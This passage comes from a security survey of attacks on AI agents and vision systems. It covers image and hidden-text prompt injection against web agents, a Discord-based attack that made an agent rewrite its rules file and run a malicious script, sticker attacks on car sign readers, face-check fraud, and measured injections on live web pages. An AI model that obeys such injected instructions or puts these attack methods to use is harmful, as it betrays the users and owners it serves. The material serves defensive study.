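OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to chat services such as Discord. In Chen and colleagues' demonstration, the attacker was an ordinary member of a public Discord channel who could post messages and images where the agent would read them but had no other rights over it.

In a simulated version, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of the files that set its rules. Even after a long automated search for better wording, text messages alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively.

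The team then attacked a real OpenClaw agent that ran on Gemini. After receiving one image and one text message, the agent changed a file it trusted, then downloaded and ran a malicious script on its owner's server. A single run shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate. The attacker also controlled the text message, which is more reach than a supplier has with only an invoice image.

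The altered file affects the agent every time it starts until somebody notices the change, even if the attacker has deleted the original post. For the table's "attempts" column, a single success here may be worth many elsewhere, because it changes how the agent treats later requests.

### Who controls which part of a web page

The people who contribute to a web page differ widely in their reach.

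| Actor | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | All text, pictures and code, and where each link leads | The user's request or the agent |
| Seller | Pictures and descriptions of their own products | Buttons, layout and competing products |
| Advertiser | The content of the space they have bought | The size of the space and the page around it |
| Commenter | The words of a comment, sometimes with a picture | The lettering, colours and position |
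| Network intruder | The whole page, if the connection is unencrypted | A properly encrypted page |

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, similarly distinguish malicious site owners from people who supply content, such as a seller with a manipulated product photograph. They also cite research on attackers who post as ordinary users of sites like Reddit and GitHub.

An intruder who breaks into a site has the same reach as its owner. Someone who controls only the network between the site and the agent, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can usually do much less, because most sites encrypt their pages. That person can block an encrypted page but can't edit it unnoticed unless the agent ignores security warnings.

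Du and colleagues explain that the attack by Wu and co-authors altered product images on shopping pages, changing under 5% of a page's pixels. A seller would therefore have had the access the attack required.

### From the whole page to one picture

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter the whole visible page, because they own the site or have taken it over. The attack, now better known as WebInject, adds a faint pattern to the page that changes no colour value by more than 16 levels on the 0–255 scale.

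Three other studies limit the attacker to a single picture. In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a seller or advertiser controls an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a small screen. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, which alters an image such as a product photograph or a profile picture. AgentHijack, by Liu and colleagues, uses a 700 by 500 pixel picture at a fixed place on a page. In all four studies, the attacker prepares the attack with white-box access to the model.

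| Attack | Area changed | What the attacker knew besides the model | What counted as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | Whole visible page | The likely request and type of monitor | The model gave the exact action, such as a click at a chosen point | 96.3–97.5% |
| MIRAGE | One picture | The rest of the page | The agent chose the intended action and button | 70.2–98.5% |
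| WebMirage | One picture | The kind of site and typical requests | The browser carried out the click | 85.4–96.2% |
| AgentHijack | One picture | The page layout and the picture's exact position | The intended change to the computer took place | 0–55.8% |

The ranges can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies tested different agents and models and defined success differently. AgentHijack's figures are lower mainly because its test was stricter. One of its five models produced the target text every time, but the intended change to the computer never happened.

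WebInject needs the most access, and a site owner who wants to send visitors to malware can simply link to it. The attack is more useful to an owner who wants agents to earn them money by clicking on a particular advertisement while human visitors see an ordinary page. Cruder methods did worse in this case. When Wang and colleagues tried visible pop-up windows with written instructions, the pop-ups succeeded at most 34.5% of the time.

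Web pages also go through a step that resembles printing and photography, because each type of monitor has a colour profile that alters the page's colours before the agent takes its screenshot. When Wang and colleagues computed a pattern directly on the screenshot and added it to the page, it failed every time. Their own attack accounted for the profile, though patterns designed for several types of monitor were slightly less reliable than those designed for one.

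Dai and colleagues rebuilt WebInject without its original code and compared it with MIRAGE on tasks from real websites. They used SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action and then finds the matching button, with four models. WebInject got the agent to the button the attacker intended in 17.2% to 75.4% of cases, and MIRAGE in 70.2% to 97.2%. The attack on the whole page therefore did worse than the attack on one picture. A site owner could always alter just that picture, so this is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. The result reflects the two search methods, and perhaps also the rebuilding of WebInject.

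They also tried plain written instructions in the same space as the MIRAGE picture. These redirected SeeAct's description of its next action in 16.0% to 35.6% of cases, compared with at least 95.0% for MIRAGE. On open models, a computed picture can therefore be much more effective than a seller's written instructions. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on commercial models, where written instructions worked and computed pictures almost never did. None of the four web studies tested a commercial model, which Wang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both list as a limitation.

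### What a seller doesn't know

A seller who uploads a photograph can't predict what will appear around it, because a shopping site may place it first or fifth in a list, next to different products for each visitor. AgentHijack depended heavily on position. The picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position where Liu and colleagues had trained it, but in none of 96 attempts at eight surrounding positions. A seller usually can't fix a picture's position, though someone who designs their own project page can.

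Han and colleagues designed WebMirage to handle this uncertainty. While preparing a picture, they varied the products around it and its place in the list, then tested it with a different set of user requests. The success rates in the table come from page arrangements that had already appeared during preparation. They swapped the picture into the page in their own browser instead of uploading it to the live site, so the tests leave out any compression by the site.

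The attack makes the agent choose the attacker's item when several would suit the request. Han and colleagues included only tasks in which the agent had picked a different item on the unaltered page, so every success changed the agent's choice. When they let SeeAct continue to the end, 86.9% of runs finished with a purchase, booking or choice of provider that favoured the attacker. The rate for the selection step alone was 90.0%, so an agent that had picked the attacker's item usually went on to finish the task with it.

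The agent chose an item unrelated to the request only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The person with the clearest motive is therefore a seller who wants to win customers from a competitor. The success rate was lowest on sites for home services, at 69.0% to 80.1% with SeeAct. The researchers suggest this is because these sites show smaller pictures and their users often ask for qualities, such as experience, that a photograph doesn't show.

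Han and colleagues also retested the method of Wu and co-authors, measuring success by the click the browser carried out. The method succeeded in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases. The original 67% is therefore weak evidence of how often a seller could change what an agent buys.

People may not notice a picture like these. Dai and colleagues showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one altered by MIRAGE and one by another attack, and asked them to choose which looked malicious. Participants picked the MIRAGE screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons, which shows that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than pop-ups and visible noise. But they never saw an untouched page beside an altered one, so the test does not show whether a site's staff would accept the picture.

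### How the agent reads decides who can reach it

A browser draws the visible web page from code. Some agents extract text from that code, others look only at a screenshot, and many do both. Similarly, a PDF can contain a layer of text separate from the visible page.

A text extractor, unlike a screenshot reader, receives text that is in a page's code but that the browser doesn't draw, such as zero-size text or the picture descriptions that sites provide for blind visitors. An extractor that skips pictures misses faint text inside them, but a vision model may read it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Chen and colleagues' contrast test. The other two commercial models didn't act on the faintest text, so even two agents that take the same screenshot can be vulnerable to different attackers.

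The table's entries for the same person and page therefore depend on how the agent reads the page. A seller who can write a hidden picture description can reach an agent that extracts text, but has to use the picture or the visible product name to reach one that reads only screenshots. A commenter's words reach both kinds of agent because they are in the code and on the screen. A job applicant can put text in a PDF's hidden layer, where an extractor will read it but a recruiter looking at the page won't see it. People have planted hidden instructions on live websites in much the same way.

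An agent that reads both the screen and the page's code can be attacked through either. All four agent set-ups in Han and colleagues' tests combine a screenshot with a list of the page's buttons and links, which some of them take from the code. However, when the researchers added written instructions to the code text of the attacker's item, the agents clicked on the item in only 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. Reading both also lets the owner compare them, and text that appears in the code but not on the screen deserves suspicion.

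A defence has to cover the input that the agent uses. Du and colleagues point out that most detectors of injected instructions need text such as the page's code, so they don't suit an agent that works from screenshots. A scan of the code would miss MIRAGE, which changes no code, but might catch the script that WebInject adds to the page.

Du and colleagues built a detector that looks for attacks in the screenshot. It scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, while GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.71. The detector took 1.81 seconds per page and GPT-4o took 14.50, a difference that matters to a user waiting for the agent to act. Neither is accurate enough for an owner to rely on it alone.

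### Pictures that change when they shrink

AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to the model, to save time and memory. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an image can look harmless to the person who sends or checks it but display written instructions once the system has shrunk it.

This can happen because a smaller picture can't hold all the original pixels. Suppose software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750. The simplest method keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction. The model then sees only one pixel in 16, while a person looking at the full-size photograph sees mostly the other 15. Better methods average neighbouring pixels, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to show the model and a person different pictures.

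For a document, the clerk's check and the model's decision then apply to different images. If s is the resizing step, the sender needs

x ∈ D and s(x) ∈ H

The image x has to look acceptable at full size, and only the shrunken version s(x) has to cause harm. A sender therefore no longer has to choose between legible instructions and a clean-looking invoice, but they need to know or guess how the recipient's software resizes images.

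Resizing can also spoil an attack. When Chen and colleagues halved the resolution, the success rate with GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to 4%. Their attacker hadn't prepared for resizing, whereas a resizing attack depends on it. The owner can defend against resizing attacks by rejecting oversized images instead of shrinking them, or by showing staff the exact picture the model receives. On a web page, the browser scales each picture to fit the layout before the agent takes its screenshot, so a seller has less control over the final size than someone who emails a file.

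## Tests of products on sale

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model on its own. A product surrounds its model with other software, which may store earlier results, ignore uncertain ones or block an action. An attacker can therefore fool the model without changing what the product does. The product can also turn a momentary mistake by its model into a lasting one.

### Stickers on signs, tried on four cars

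Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands in the US. Each model detects road signs with a camera and displays them to the driver.

The researchers assumed an attacker who could put printed stickers on signs but knew nothing about the cars' software. They therefore computed the sticker patterns using two publicly available detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' systems. They used RP2, SIB and FTE, the only published attacks that had hidden a real sign from a model other than the one used to design the sticker.

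One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs and one recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks and two detectors gave six stickers to try on each pairing, or 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign means before the car passed it.

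Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs and the rest never did, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on other models.

| Car | Sign | Stickers that worked | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
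| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The average of 6.67% doesn't describe the risk to any of these cars. To hide a stop sign from car 2, an attacker needs only one sticker that works, and can rent the same model to test stickers on. Testing a full set of signs took the team a little over two hours per car. A sticker that works on car 2 would do nothing to the other car that reads stop signs, whereas knocking the sign down would affect both.

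Wang and colleagues tested only on the roof of a car park, at its speed limit of 5 mph and on sunny afternoons. They rebuilt the attacks themselves because none of the original teams had released its code. When they repeated the original tests on research models, their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain so many failures.

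Three runs are also very few, since a sticker that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But if many of the stickers had worked about half the time, some combinations would have given mixed results, and none did.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. This estimate seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four brands.

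### Cars that remember a sign

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. The researchers parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving on. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, and cleared it only after passing the spot. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one frame to the next, typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

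With such a memory, one correct detection is enough for the car to display a real sign. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once. If the chance of success at each moment is p, there are m such moments and they are independent, then

P(hiding works) = pᵐ and P(appearing works) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

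Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten moments, and each result is independent of the others. Hiding the sign requires success at all ten moments, so it works in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches, while making a false sign appear requires only one success and works almost every time. Even an attack that works 10% of the time per moment would make a false sign appear in about 65% of approaches.

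In practice, the moments are not independent, because the sticker and the light change little as the car approaches. In the extreme case, where an attack works either throughout an approach or not at all, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time. A car with this memory also no longer decides from a single image, so H, its set of harmful inputs, has to contain whole sequences of frames.

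Speed matters because it sets the number of moments, which is roughly

m = d / (v t)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Over 30 metres, with t at one second, a car has about 13 moments at 5 mph but fewer than three at 25 mph. If the attack works 90% of the time at each moment, hiding the sign then succeeds in about 24% of approaches at the lower speed and 75% at the higher one. The slow test may therefore have made hiding attacks look harder than they would be on a road.

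Wang and colleagues reassessed the published attacks with a version of these formulas, using research models and ordinary road speeds. RP2 hid a stop sign from the model it was built for in 56.8% of frames, averaged over distances up to 30 metres. But from 5 to 10 metres it worked in only 10% of frames, so a car with memory would very probably detect the sign there. Allowing for memory lowers the attack's success rate to 6.6%.

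The SIB paper describes a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the model used to design them, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective when judged frame by frame. When the calculation includes memory, the appearing attack does better, at 87.6% against 45.1% for hiding. On six other models, the figures are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. The team calculated these figures from measurements on research models and didn't show false signs to the four cars. The figures still suggest that a threat map for a car should give as much attention to people who can put up a poster as to people who can put a sticker on a sign.

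Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason so many attacks failed on the real cars, but it doesn't fully explain their results. Car 1 resisted all six stickers even though it doesn't remember stop signs, and car 2, which does remember them, was the only car that any sticker fooled. The researchers speculate that car 2's maker may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms or used an older type of model, but they could not inspect the detector.

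### A home security camera

HiddenLayer, a security company, tested Wyze home cameras, which can alert their owners when they detect a person. Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI'll Be Watching You* how they used a software flaw, since fixed, to take full control of cameras in their possession. They could then run any image through the detector and read its confidence scores, which it doesn't normally report.

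With this control they changed the camera's settings so that it stopped reporting people, or reported a person as a package. Neither change involves an image, so an attacker who has broken into the device this way doesn't need any of the five channels, and a more robust model wouldn't stop them.

The researchers also held up a large printed picture, as a burglar could do from the doorstep. The camera alerts its owner to a person only if the score for "person" is above 0.5. With a photograph of a car held in front of someone, the camera detected no person and reported a vehicle with a score of 0.87. When the researchers digitally covered the photograph and ran the image again, the score for "person" was 0.82. With a photograph of a dog, that score was 0.45, compared with 0.81 when the photograph was covered.

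In the dog's case, the model still partly recognised the person, and the alert failed because the score fell just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the same picture would not have stopped the alert. The camera also detected the dog, so an owner who receives alerts about pets might have looked anyway.

The printed pictures worked inconsistently, depending on distance and angle, and the researchers give no success rate. They had also used the scores to choose the pictures. A burglar could buy the same camera and practise, but would have to guess how the victim's camera is mounted, and a neighbour might notice the poster. Tracey and colleagues judged the pictures unsuitable for a realistic attack. According to SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), they considered the research as a whole too impractical to threaten owners.

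### Agents tested by their own developer

Agent developers test new models for prompt injection before release, and some publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. Anthropic published detailed figures with its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026.

In the computer-use test, an automated attacker supplied by the security firm Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its graphical display. Anthropic's own browser test had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks reached the agent through screenshots or the text of a page, and a program checked whether they had worked. The attacker had far more attempts and knowledge than the researchers allowed themselves with the cars. Anthropic calls it "deliberately permissive" because a real attacker seldom gets so many attempts or knows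 so much about the target.

Anthropic ran each model with and without safeguards. The computer-use tests used probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser tests used the product's "auto mode", which combines probes with a second check that can block a dangerous action. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempted attack succeeded, with the models set to reason before answering.

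| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the browser tests, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios, but in none once auto mode was on, which shows how much safer a product can be than its model. In computer use, the probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded but hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, so an owner can't assume that safeguards that work in a browser will work as well elsewhere.

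Averages can mislead here, as they did with the cars. Without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded (0.54%). But all the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in every 13 tries.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the zero rate with OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The zero rate covers 129 scenarios in one product with its strongest safeguards on. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Customers who leave auto mode off still have the probes, but Anthropic didn't include that setting in the browser test.

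### How the number of attempts changes the result

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would be over 99% likely to succeed within 25 tries. The 78.6% rate after 200 attempts therefore suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others.

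A seller whose product photo appears on a popular website may get 200 attempts in a morning, while a supplier who sends one invoice a month gets 12 a year.

Gray Swan's separate benchmark allows a rough comparison between developers. The firm built it with other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic itself ran the comparison between its own product and its competitors'.

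| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Claude models had no added safeguards. Anthropic tested the other models through their public services, which may have added safeguards of their own, so any bias from this difference would favour its competitors.

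Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than the larger Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), most of its remaining weakness is in graphical computer use, where the agent works from screenshots.

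### What the developers' tests leave out

Anthropic's headline rates combine attacks that the agent saw in a screenshot with attacks that it read as text, so they don't show how often an attack by a seller who controls only a photograph would succeed.

Anthropic also defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in a tool's results, such as an email or web page. An invoice that a clerk attaches to a request falls outside this definition because it arrives in the user's own message. Chen and colleagues attacked commercial models through the user's message, so Anthropic's lower rates don't contradict theirs.

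Developers also have to test on pages that can't harm anyone. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests Chrome's browsing agent on thousands of simulated websites. The agent visits what looks like a real address while software supplies a copy of the site, partly because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Simulated sites make a test safe and repeatable, but they contain only the kinds of page and attack that the developer thought of.

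Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an instruction injected on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

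That finding is about injected instructions in general, not images, but it affects how to fill in the table for web pages. A commenter can still write only a few words on one page, but the agent may also have access to the user's email or bank account in another tab. The possible harm therefore depends on what the agent can open as well as what the commenter can write.

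## Case reports and measurements of real attacks

Researchers choose which channels to test, so records of real attacks help show which ones people use when they have something to gain. These records come mostly from prosecutors, security companies and one very large study of web pages. Few of the attacks in them required any knowledge of machine learning.

### A face check at a Chinese tax office

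MITRE ATLAS, an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a fraud committed through a camera feed. According to the summary in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, two people in China got past the Shanghai tax office's face recognition, starting in 2018. They set up a shell company and used the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how they used an app that acts as a camera to feed the face check a generated video of someone else. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group had bought people's photographs and personal details on an online black market.

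The person being checked controlled the feed, as a bank customer does when using their own phone, so the fraudsters apparently didn't have to break into the tax office's computers.

Accounts differ on how much the fraudsters made. The AVID entry says the pair collected $77 million, while the South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. Forgers typically sell such invoices for a fraction of their face value to businesses that want to claim false expenses, so the invoices' value is not the amount collected. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) repeats the $77 million figure and says the fraudsters invoiced the government itself. The newspaper's version seems more plausible, and it leaves the fraudsters' actual profit unknown.

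A report by Yuan Wei (袁玮, 2021) in a Shanghai newspaper describes what is probably the same case, though it doesn't name the tax office. While handling a very large invoice fraud, prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district came across the people who had got past a government platform's face check. These people had turned purchased portraits into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, movements such checks often ask for. The courts convicted them of misusing personal information. The fraud came to light through the invoices, and the report doesn't mention any alarm from the face check.

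### Selling a way past the check

The people in the Hongkou case also helped others get past face checks in payment, security, shopping and government apps. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a similar trade in Guangzhou, where courts imposed prison sentences and fines on people who sold personal information and used AI to help buyers make fake face-check videos.

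This trade affects two columns of the table, because the buyer of a video needs almost no technical knowledge and one skilled seller can supply attempts against many services. An identity service will therefore underestimate the risk if it considers only whether its typical customer could make such a video.

An impostor doesn't always need to tamper with the camera feed. The New Jersey man who got past ID.me used fake licences and wigs, so he changed what was in front of the camera. His case and the tax case were both large frauds against public bodies. In both, the attackers wanted the system to accept a particular false identity, because a random misreading of a face would have earned them nothing.

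A newer ATLAS entry describes a test. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that staff at iProov, a company that sells face checks, used widely available face-swap and virtual-camera software to open an account under a false identity in a test environment. The exercise shows that the method still worked against at least one set of checks, but it isn't evidence of a crime, and iProov benefits if customers worry about such attacks. A reader who counts every ATLAS entry as a real incident would wrongly include this test alongside the tax fraud.

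### Documents and emails with a message for the machine

Barracuda, an email security vendor, described a campaign in October 2026 that attacked a person and an AI assistant with the same email. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen passwords or malware. Hidden text could make the assistant summarising the inbox present the message as legitimate or urgent, so even a recipient who had overlooked the email might open it.

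Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told the assistant to add a false task to its summary, asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details. In another example, a job applicant hid text in a résumé to get the top score from a screening program. Each sender's access was an email address or an application form. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was or give a count of successes or losses for the examples.

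Academic authors have used the same trick as the job applicant. In 2025, journalists found preprints containing hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. The authors hoped to get published, and reviewers who pasted papers into a chatbot made the attack possible. Hidden text is easy to prove by selecting the text on the page or extracting it from the file.

Most of these messages are in the text of a document or email, not in its images. The common hiding methods Barracuda lists are comments in the code, text styled to be invisible, encoded data and zero-width characters. An assistant that worked from a screenshot of the email would receive none of them. The reports also don't describe instructions inside a picture, like those Chen and colleagues used successfully against commercial models.

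Edited photographs are harder to classify. Insurers have reported claims in which damage was added to a picture of an undamaged car, and a forger can alter a receipt or cheque in the same way. Such a forgery can fool a clerk as well as a model. It counts as an attack on an AI system if a model makes the decision, but the sender may not know or care whether a model or a person checks the picture. A survey of fraudulent claims would therefore measure how many people alter images, but not how many intend to fool a model.

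There is even less documented evidence that clinics alter scans to get paid, the motive Finlayson and colleagues proposed. Raff and colleagues argue that somebody who wants to change a diagnosis can change the medical record more easily than the image. They add that hospitals don't yet seem to suffer such attacks, and that criminals who target hospitals concentrate on ransomware because it pays better. Their argument is strongest for outsiders, because a clinic that bills an insurer already controls both the scan and the record and would alter whichever the insurer checks less carefully.

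### Injected instructions on the public web

Web pages are the only channel where anyone has measured attacks on a large scale. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by grouping and manual inspection, because an article about the attack may contain the same phrases.

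The paper reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. At that rate, an agent visiting random pages would seldom encounter one, although the paper calls injection widespread. But agents don't visit pages at random, and injection rates were higher for job listings and shopping sites, even among some of the more popular sites.

The archive also shows who put the instructions there.

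| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributor of content such as a job advert | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenter or other user | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Site operators account for about four in five injections, which fits their greater reach. But one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages with a single setting, so page counts overstate how many operators do it. Commenters placed few injections, but these appeared on 81 hosts, which suggests that many sites publish comments containing them.

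Khodayari and colleagues added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Because they searched these services for suspicious phrases, the extra pages help describe the injections but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Some injections had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
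| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret information | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Many of these actors are defending their own pages from software that collects text. The paper classifies disruption as offensive, but an operator who fills a scraper's output with nonsense may have the same purpose as one who forbids copying. Job applicants account for 48 of the promotional injections. Theft of secrets, the aim in many laboratory experiments, is very rare among these cases.

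The injections also had little effect. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, presented each page in four text formats and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, because that removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. A model that only summarises a page can't buy anything or send a message, so the test doesn't measure the harm an agent might do.

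Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time, so one edit can reach agents for a year or more.

### What a screenshot would have shown

About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as code comments and the HTTP headers sent with a page. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded those pages in January 2026, they found 236 injections that a person could see and 2,703 hidden by the page's styling. Most of the rest had disappeared.

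An agent that reads only screenshots could therefore have seen at least 236 of the 15,387 injections, or about 1.5%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility standard that some legible grey text also fails. They also counted text outside the visible part of the page as concealed, though an agent might reach it by scrolling.

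The study didn't examine the content of pictures, so it would not have counted a seller's photograph that contained written instructions or a computed pattern like MIRAGE. Reading the text in every picture would find some written instructions but miss the patterns, and it would take much more computing. The low figure for visible text therefore can't be used to estimate how many people have tried altered pictures.

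Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis which found that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both their work and Google's are reasons to keep measuring injections in web page text. The rate of injections in images is still unknown.

### Two scams aimed at agents

Zscaler, another security vendor, found two live campaigns targeting AI agents, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In the first, a site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the second, a site imitated DeBank, which tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and asked agents to treat it as the real DeBank.

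The operators owned the sites, so they could change everything on the page. They manipulated search results to attract agents and hid the instructions in the page's code or off the edge of the screen. An agent that works from screenshots would have missed the hidden text, but it could still have been deceived by the visible imitation.

Zscaler built its own agent and tried it with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the false DeBank site, but none did when the agent also had the real site for comparison. These tests don't establish that any customer's agent paid. Zscaler sells protection against online attacks and has an interest in publicising new ones, but a live site that requests payment is still better evidence of intent than a laboratory demonstration.

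The first site also tried to cheat human developers. Adding a trap for agents cost its operators very little, so they may have done it without expecting it to earn much.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The scams used plain language, as did the injections in Common Crawl. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had claimed more broadly that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given adversarial research a low priority. To compute a gradient, an attacker needs a copy of the model or a substitute for it.

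Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a model to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found decades-old techniques.

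This is good evidence that simple tricks can trouble a working product. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. If a computed attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the sample would have excluded that page. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work, they acknowledged this gap and answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

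In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the team that submitted first needed 608 and came third. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A real criminal might prefer the quicker method, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The table's "attempts" column should therefore record how many tries an actor can get, without assuming that the actor will try to use few.

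The cases from 2025 and 2026 fit the claim. The web and email attackers wrote instructions in words. The people who beat the Chinese face checks used software that generates faces, and there is no sign in the reports that they computed a pattern against the recogniser. AVID classifies the tax case as an "adversarial example", which is correct only in the broad sense of the term. Chen and colleagues' results on commercial models give attackers a reason to keep using written instructions.

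Researchers outside image recognition also still rely on the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for intruders, cites the same group to support the statement that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients. For altered pictures, the claim fits the record but is largely untested, because neither the study of web pages nor the vendors' reports looked for computed patterns.

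### Eight attacks described as real

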